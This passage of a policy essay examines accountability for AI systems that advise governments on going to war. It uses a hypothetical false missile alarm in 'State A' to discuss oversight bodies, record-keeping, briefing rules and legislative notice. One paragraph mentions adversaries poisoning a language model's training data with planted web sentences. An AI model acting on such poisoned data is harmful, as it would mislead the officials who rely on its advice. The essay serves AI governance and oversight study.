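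The minister's responsibility depends on whether the minister approved the firing authority and knew the false-alarm rate. The chief executive is still not a leader, and neither is the official, unless the official gave the system authority to fire without asking the cabinet. If a previous president had approved the system and the present one took office that week, the prosecutor would probably have to look at the former president, who may never have seen the test results.

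## Designing decision systems so that responsibility can be traced

State A's officials had every figure they needed to see that the alarm was probably false, but nobody had the job of combining them, and the form that reached the president had room for only one figure. A government can correct faults like these in peacetime. In August 2025 Erskine published *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the policy recommendations of an Australian National University project with 22 researchers, including lawyers, engineers and philosophers. Australia's defence department funded the project and many of the recommendations are addressed to it, but other governments face the same choices in roughly the same order.

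### Ruling out some uses

Before buying an AI system, a government has to decide what it will never let the system do. The Australian project's contributors disagree about how much to forbid. The sociologist Jenny Davis would prohibit any automation of the decision to use force and leave that decision to senior officers and intelligence specialists with basic training in AI. Deeks would forbid less, but she wants leaders to give clear instructions on when an autonomous system may use force. She also wants them to hesitate before fielding one that is no more accurate than people, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear deterrence, would limit the purposes for which governments use AI-assisted warnings. He supports using them to help forces evade an attack and to check compliance with arms control agreements.

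A ban on automated attacks would have prevented the attack in the last variation of the worked case, in which missiles hit B's bases without anyone approving the launch. But a state that waits for a human decision may lose ships or aircraft that a faster response would have saved. An exception for shooting down incoming missiles would answer much of this objection, because an interceptor fired over a state's own territory does not bomb another state.

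The ban can lose its meaning if the person who must approve an attack has only a few seconds and no grounds for refusing. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, describe this happening in AI-assisted targeting, where incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability undermine human oversight that nominally meets the requirement. Targeting staff may approve hundreds of targets, whereas a cabinet seldom decides on war, so the pressure to approve without thinking should be weaker for a cabinet, though it may still be strong in the middle of the night. Neil Renic, another contributor to the project, suggests testing how fast a decision can go before people stop exercising real control, for example in virtual reality exercises run at different speeds. A government could then set a minimum time for approval, which is easier to enforce than a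 general promise of human control.

### A named official for each system

Assaad and Williams recommend that governments document what a decision-support system does and what the people working with it are responsible for. The simplest way to do this is to name one official for each system, who must know its error rates, approve any change to its settings and be able to switch it off. In State A, that official would have been responsible for combining the test results with the base rate.

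Naming an official to answer for an AI system creates a temptation to blame only that person. Erskine therefore wants governments to state that political and military leaders remain responsible for going to war, and that advice from an AI system neither shifts nor reduces that responsibility. The official's rank also matters, because a junior official cannot refuse a minister who wants a lower alert threshold, while a very senior one may sign whatever the staff have prepared. Capable people may also avoid a post that makes them answerable for a system nobody can fully explain, unless it gives them real power to suspend that system.

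A ministry often approves a system once, when it buys it, and never reviews that approval. Writing about company boards, Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that the name of the model, its provider and its audit report describe a system as reviewed, "not necessarily as operating". The board has to renew its approval whenever conditions change. Assaad and Williams similarly recommend that risk assessments for systems used in decisions on force identify in advance the events that require a new assessment. For a warning system, these might include a new version of the model, a new source of data, a change in the alert threshold or the start of a crisis. They also suggest an independent regulator to check that the assessments happen, with nuclear safety as a starting point.

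### Integrators

The State A official who connected the warning system and designed the one-page form was an integrator. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) use this word in *Integrators at war* for the project managers, lawyers, engineers and interface specialists who fit an AI system into the way a government already works. Developers usually know little about politics or military operations, and the ministers, generals and analysts who use the system often know little about the technology. Integrators have to explain each group to the other. Ideally they join before the model exists, so that they can tell developers how leaders will use it. Later they test it, train its users, maintain it and plan for the day it has to be shut down.

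Poor integration can undermine technology that works. Müller and colleagues cite the Japanese navy in the Second World War, which reused codewords and so let American codebreakers confirm that it was about to attack Midway. A year later the Japanese transmitted the full itinerary of their commander, Admiral Yamamoto, and the Americans decrypted it and shot down his aircraft. In 2025 senior American officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one official's phone had stored the wrong number. The encryption did not fail in that case either. The officials had used an ordinary app for war planning, and nobody had the job of asking whether that was wise.

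A bad forecast of war is harder to detect than a broken cipher. If an enemy acts on a secret message, the sender has some reason to suspect the cipher is broken. A government that attacks because a system predicted an attack by another state may never learn whether that state would have attacked, so it can go on trusting a system that is usually wrong.

Müller and colleagues offer integrators "10 pillars" that cover a system's life from the question of whether to build it to the emergency plan. Their example is an imaginary government that adapts an off-the-shelf language model for decisions on force. The integrator would first ask whether anyone can use such a model responsibly for this purpose, and whether the existing procedure, with no model, is better. It would then investigate the training data, which an adversary could have corrupted by filling web pages with a sentence such as "never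 attack country X". If the government went ahead, the integrator might limit how fast it could act, in case another state's model was reacting to its own. Several people would have to verify the advice independently before any attack, and there would be one central way to shut the model down. The integrator would also advise the government to have a restitution policy ready in case it attacked without justification.

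The pillars come from the researchers' work on ethics in mathematics, and the researchers have used them in industry and teaching. Applying them to war is a thought experiment, and its weak point is the power of the users. Integrators may be temporary contractors, and the users include ministers who can overrule or dismiss them, so an integrator who sees a problem may keep quiet. Ordinary testing is also difficult, because a system with five users who change at every election produces little feedback. A powerful user who finds the safeguards irritating may switch from the official version to the free public one, leaving no official record of the advice.

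Müller and colleagues recommend strengthening integrators through compulsory training, contracts that reflect how critical the work is to safety, and required discussions with users. Ministers can also send an assistant to the discussions. Hardly any universities teach the subject, so qualified integrators will be scarce and probably expensive. Protecting integrators from dismissal might help more than any of these measures, because the official in State A needed the confidence to tell a minister that the brochure's phrase was misleading at least as much as they needed a course in statistics.

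### Briefings that give error rates and dissent

Leaders tend to like forms with a single number. Müller and colleagues cite a 2003 American experiment with military planning software, in which users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer method the tool offered. A briefing rule has to require more than a single number, but not so much detail that leaders won't read the briefing.

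Half a page would be enough for a warning like State A's. It would give the chance of a false alarm as a count, such as 11 in 13, along with the base rate used to calculate it and the name of the person who chose that rate. It would list the main evidence, anything important that the system did not consider, and how much time remained for checks. Assessment staff who disagreed would each add a signed sentence explaining why.

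Erskine worries that AI systems bring "unwarranted certainty and singularity" to judgments about whether a war is permissible. She recommends designing them so that no one can mistake them for responsible agents, with reminders of their limits and cues that the decision belongs to the user. Yee-Kuang Heng wants a "challenge function" in Australia's defence assessments, with staff who routinely question AI-assisted intelligence in normal times so that doing so in a crisis isn't unusual. Müller and colleagues suggest a separate in-house system that would compare a model's output with legal and military doctrine and quickly tell users about any discrepancy.

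These safeguards take time, and a dissent can delay a response to a real attack. They can also become routine. Readers soon stop noticing a warning that appears in the same words on every page, and colleagues learn to discount an official whose duty is always to object. A figure that changes from week to week is harder to ignore, and a sentence from an analyst who really disagrees is more useful than an assigned objection. Erskine and Davis point out that an institution can also make deference part of its procedure, for instance by allowing less time to check a prediction. A briefing rule should therefore set the time for checks as well as the contents of the page.

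### Records of outputs and model versions

Courts and inquiries need the prompts, outputs, settings, input data and documentation. Müller and colleagues found that off-the-shelf language models largely lack documentation, so an integrator has to write most of it from scratch. Because suppliers update their models, the ministry's contract should oblige the supplier to preserve each version that the ministry used, or to hand over a copy. Deeks recommends contracts that let the ministry see the data, the training process and the known limitations. She also wants governments to openly review any AI error in the field, and suggests modelling this on the reviews that armed forces carry out after harming civilians.

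Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for traceability in every military AI system and distinguishes several reasons why people cannot see how an output arose. There may be no human-readable reasoning, the explanation may be classified or a trade secret, or nobody may have had the time or training to write anything down. Good record-keeping solves only the last problem, and contracts can reduce the secrecy, but neither can explain why a neural network misidentified lorries as an invasion force.

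The machine's records may also displace records of human deliberation. Erskine and Davis observe that an organisation can easily point to a documented output as the decisive factor, even though nobody can audit the steps that produced it. An inquiry might find a complete log of the alarm but no record of the conversation in which the president decided to believe it. The rule should also cover that conversation, including who was in the room, what they asked and why they accepted the answer.

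People speak less freely when they know somebody is taking notes, and an archive of a leader's doubts would interest foreign spies and political opponents. The real discussion will therefore probably move elsewhere, even if the official log is complete. According to the journalist who received the Signal messages, the national security adviser had set some of them to disappear. No logging system can prevent that, but a law making it an offence to hold such discussions outside official channels would at least discourage it. Depositing a sealed copy of the logs with a court or the national archive would also stop the ministry from deleting them on its own.

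### Proxy responsibility and the oversight body

These measures make it easier to discover what people did, but they do not settle who should answer when everybody followed the rules and the system was still wrong. Sienknecht (2024) proposed "proxy responsibility" for that situation, meaning that a person takes responsibility for the decisions of an agent that cannot bear responsibility itself, as a dog's owner does for a bite. She argues that the more autonomous the machine, the denser the network of people who answer for it must be.

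Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, her contribution to the Australian project, proposes an AI oversight body to make this possible. The body would include experts in law, ethics and technology, members of civil society, integrators, developers and decision-makers. It would sit within the armed forces and have strong links to political, legal and economic institutions. It would advise each group involved in a decision to use force but could not make the decision itself. A related conference paper, *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), adds that the government should divide the decision process into compartments.

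The scheme might work as follows in State A, where the posts are invented for the example. The government divides the process into compartments for data collection, the system's assessment, the briefing, legal advice and the order. It then identifies the compartment in which a machine does what a person used to do, here the assessment that B will attack. Before the system enters service, the head of the warning staff agrees to answer for its assessments as though an analyst on the staff had written them. The oversight body gives the head of the warning staff the test results and explains them.

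When the alarm sounds at 2 a.m., a duty member of the body joins the call. The member reports that most such alarms are false, says whether the night's data look normal, and reminds the president that the law allows force only when it is really necessary. The head of the warning staff then either stands by the alarm or withdraws it, and the president decides. If the war turns out to have been a mistake, an inquiry can ask the head of the warning staff why they stood by the alarm, the duty member what advice they gave, and the president why they considered that enough to use force.

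Sienknecht claims that the body creates the preconditions for attributing responsibility to individuals. In the example, the compartments show who the person is, the advice removes the excuse of not understanding the system, and the person has agreed to the role in advance. This responsibility is moral and political, and could lead to a resignation or disciplinary action. The head of the warning staff would not be guilty of aggression, because the Rome Statute requires a leader's position and personal knowledge, and nobody can take on another person's knowledge by agreement.

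### Scapegoats, delay and leaders who ignore advice

A government embarrassed by a mistaken war could easily use a designated proxy as a scapegoat. The risk is greatest if the proxy is blamed without having had any power, so the head of the warning staff in the example should be able to withdraw the system in peacetime and refuse to endorse an alarm in a crisis. They should also have the right to publish a reply to any finding. Spreading the role among several people would make a single scapegoat less likely, but Sienknecht's dense web could then recreate the problem of many hands that it was meant to solve. A short list of proxies, each with a defined area of responsibility, seems the best compromise, although Sienknecht concedes that "a substitute is never as good as the original".

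Osonde Osoba describes a hypothetical scenario in which inefficient procedures for responsible AI slow a state's decisions, which weakens deterrence because an adversary may expect a slow response. He still favours light governance, and proposes a minimal standard, adapted from the private sector, that military institutions could adopt to build a culture of accountability. He argues that even a few requirements can help because they develop judgment along with technical knowledge. He adds that technical explanations of a model will not by themselves settle who is accountable, and recommends regular exercises in which a "red team" looks for weaknesses as an enemy would.

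A minimal standard costs little, and a ministry could adopt it much sooner than it could set up a new institution. But it is also the easiest kind of rule to satisfy without changing practice, and outsiders have difficulty inspecting a culture. Osoba's standard and Sienknecht's body are compatible, so a state could begin with the standard and add the body once it has systems that warrant one.

The objection about delay is stronger when less time is available. State A had until dawn, and one telephone call to a duty member would have taken a few minutes. If missiles are ten minutes away, the body can do nothing useful during the crisis and has to do its work beforehand, by testing the system and advising on the conditions for a response. Governments can also create the shortage of time themselves. Discussing attacks in wartime, Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses an AI-enabled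 method that leaves less time for checks cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The argument would apply equally to a government whose own procedure left its president two minutes to think.

The body could not bind a leader, and probably should not. In most states the constitution gives the decision on war to elected leaders or parliament, and a panel of experts with a veto would be hard to justify to voters. But the body can make it visible when a leader ignores its advice. If the leader had to sign a short statement of reasons before acting against that advice, the leader could not easily claim ignorance later, though the body would have no more power. A leader could still avoid the body by not calling it, so the military order should record whether anyone consulted it.

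The body Sienknecht proposes would sit inside the military and include developers and decision-makers, so some of its members would be reviewing their own work. Her description of it as a mechanism of democratic oversight is therefore optimistic. It could give good advice, but a government would still need someone outside the executive to examine what happened.

### Telling the legislature

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that a state should notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber operations. The duty would cover offensive systems that can act without a person approving each engagement and might affect civilian infrastructure, but not defensive tools. The government would tell the committee the target scope and the foreseeable collateral effects, and confirm that it had assessed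 proportionality and established internally who deployed and commanded the system. The committee would not see the underlying secret evidence, but would afterwards publish a redacted finding with no legal force.

Malik and colleagues compared oversight committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. Five of them have some statutory access to secrets and can meet in private, but at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, because the laws that give committees secret material often withhold particular operations from them. Australia's law excludes past, current and proposed operations. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is no longer in progress. France withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them, and Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the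 armed forces' cyber units. The exception is the American intelligence committees, which could receive a notice only about operations run under intelligence law. For military cyber operations, Congress receives a quarterly briefing, whereas the Pentagon must report a raid to kill or capture a named person within 48 hours.

The count depends on the researchers' reading of the statutes. Three separate runs of a language model on the same laws produced the same count, with exactly one of the six able to receive the notice, but this is a weaker check than a second team of lawyers would provide.

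Malik and colleagues model their reform on Canada, where a minister can keep a committee away from an operation in progress but must give reasons, and the bar ends when the operation does. They would add the duty to notify at the time of authorisation. To guard against empty paperwork, they rely on the committee's power to question in private the staff who carried out the internal review, since several people would find it much harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to write a false summary. They admit that nobody has tested this idea in secret oversight, and that legislators tend to neglect such laborious work. An executive could also avoid the duty by never completing the internal finding that triggers it, so Malik and colleagues would attach the duty to the authorisation itself.

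The proposal concerns cyber operations, which a parliament might not learn about without notice, but it would learn anyway that its country had bombed a neighbour. Notice within 72 hours would also have come too late in the original worked case, where the strikes ended two hours after the alarm. A notice requirement would be much more useful for automated self-defence. If State A's law had required notice of the president's decision to let the system fire by itself, the committee would have known at least 39 days before the missiles were launched, and would probably have asked first about false alarms. For decision-support systems, a legislature could ask for notice, together with error rates, when the ministry puts a system into service or changes its alert threshold. That would reveal nothing about a current operation, so it might fit within the existing bargain over secrecy.

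### What governments have agreed

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) notes that groups of states have accepted only non-binding principles on military AI, and that competing interests hamper further agreement. NATO adopted principles in 2021 and revised them in 2024. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, they provide that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Military AI summits have also produced declarations since the first summit in The Hague in 2023. At that summit the Dutch government set up an expert commission, GC REAIM, which published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. In the same month 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons.

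Most of this concerns weapons and the conduct of fighting. The Seoul "Blueprint for Action" of 2024 is a partial exception. It mentions the UN Charter but does not explain what a state should do when software advises it to attack. On nuclear weapons, it calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them, and "informing" appears to extend this beyond launch to decision support. No comparable sentence covers a decision to start a conventional war.

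In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. That mandate was wide enough for the Australian project to submit its recommendations, which the Secretary-General summarised in his June 2025 report, as Erskine and Miller describe. States and other groups met in Geneva for informal exchanges in June 2026 under a later resolution. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, regard the recent UN discussions as an additional forum for developing international norms. In its briefing for the Geneva meeting, Human Rights Watch complained that states had limited themselves to abstract language about "responsibility", but its own proposals deal mainly with targeting and the protection of civilians rather than leaders' decisions to use force.

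No intergovernmental text sets rules specifically for AI in the decision to go to war, apart from the nuclear pledges. Erskine and Miller suggest this is because software that writes an assessment does not look like a weapon, much of it also has civilian uses, governments deliberate on war in secret, and few of them want outsiders to limit how they do it. Müller and colleagues argue that the duty to review new weapons, in Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, should arguably extend to systems that advise on war. That would be useful, but the article covers weapons and the "means or method of warfare", and a forecast that reaches a president before any fighting is hard to classify as either.

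States could take a smaller step without a new treaty. Article 51 of the UN Charter already requires them to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and they could agree to say in those reports whether an automated assessment was the main evidence of the attack. Müller and colleagues think it unclear whether the use of AI changes the reporting duty. Some states would lie or refuse, but a government that gave the Council and its own inquiry different accounts could be asked to explain the difference.

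### Whom better records would help

Records would help a prosecutor most where somebody rigged the system. In the variation in which State A's defence minister lowered the alert threshold, the main evidence would be the log of the change and the message that ordered it. Without them, the minister could claim to have been surprised by the alarm. In the original version, equally good records would help the president. The archived form, which gave a single figure of 90 per cent, is excellent evidence that the president believed the alarm, and even a complete record of the president's carelessness would not prove knowledge that the alarm was false.

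Briefing rules could change the outcome of a case more than logs could, because they change what a leader knows. As in the variation with the analyst's memo, the ICC might still acquit a president who had read the true figure, but the president would have to explain the decision to voters after newspapers had published the form.

Most leaders who kept good records would probably use them to show good faith, and some would follow the procedure for that reason alone. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because the president can only acquire the evidence by making the telephone call and reading the dissent, which is the purpose of the procedure. A leader determined on war could stage the whole process, consult the oversight body and attack anyway. But the file would then prove that the leader had received the warnings, so staging the process would protect the leader only if the warnings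 were vague.

The governments most likely to plan aggression are also the least likely to keep honest logs, and system design can do little about that. A legal duty to keep them would still help after a change of government. If the law requires a ministry to keep its logs for ten years, a missing file is a breach of the law rather than a routine deletion, and investigators can begin by questioning the official named as responsible for the system.
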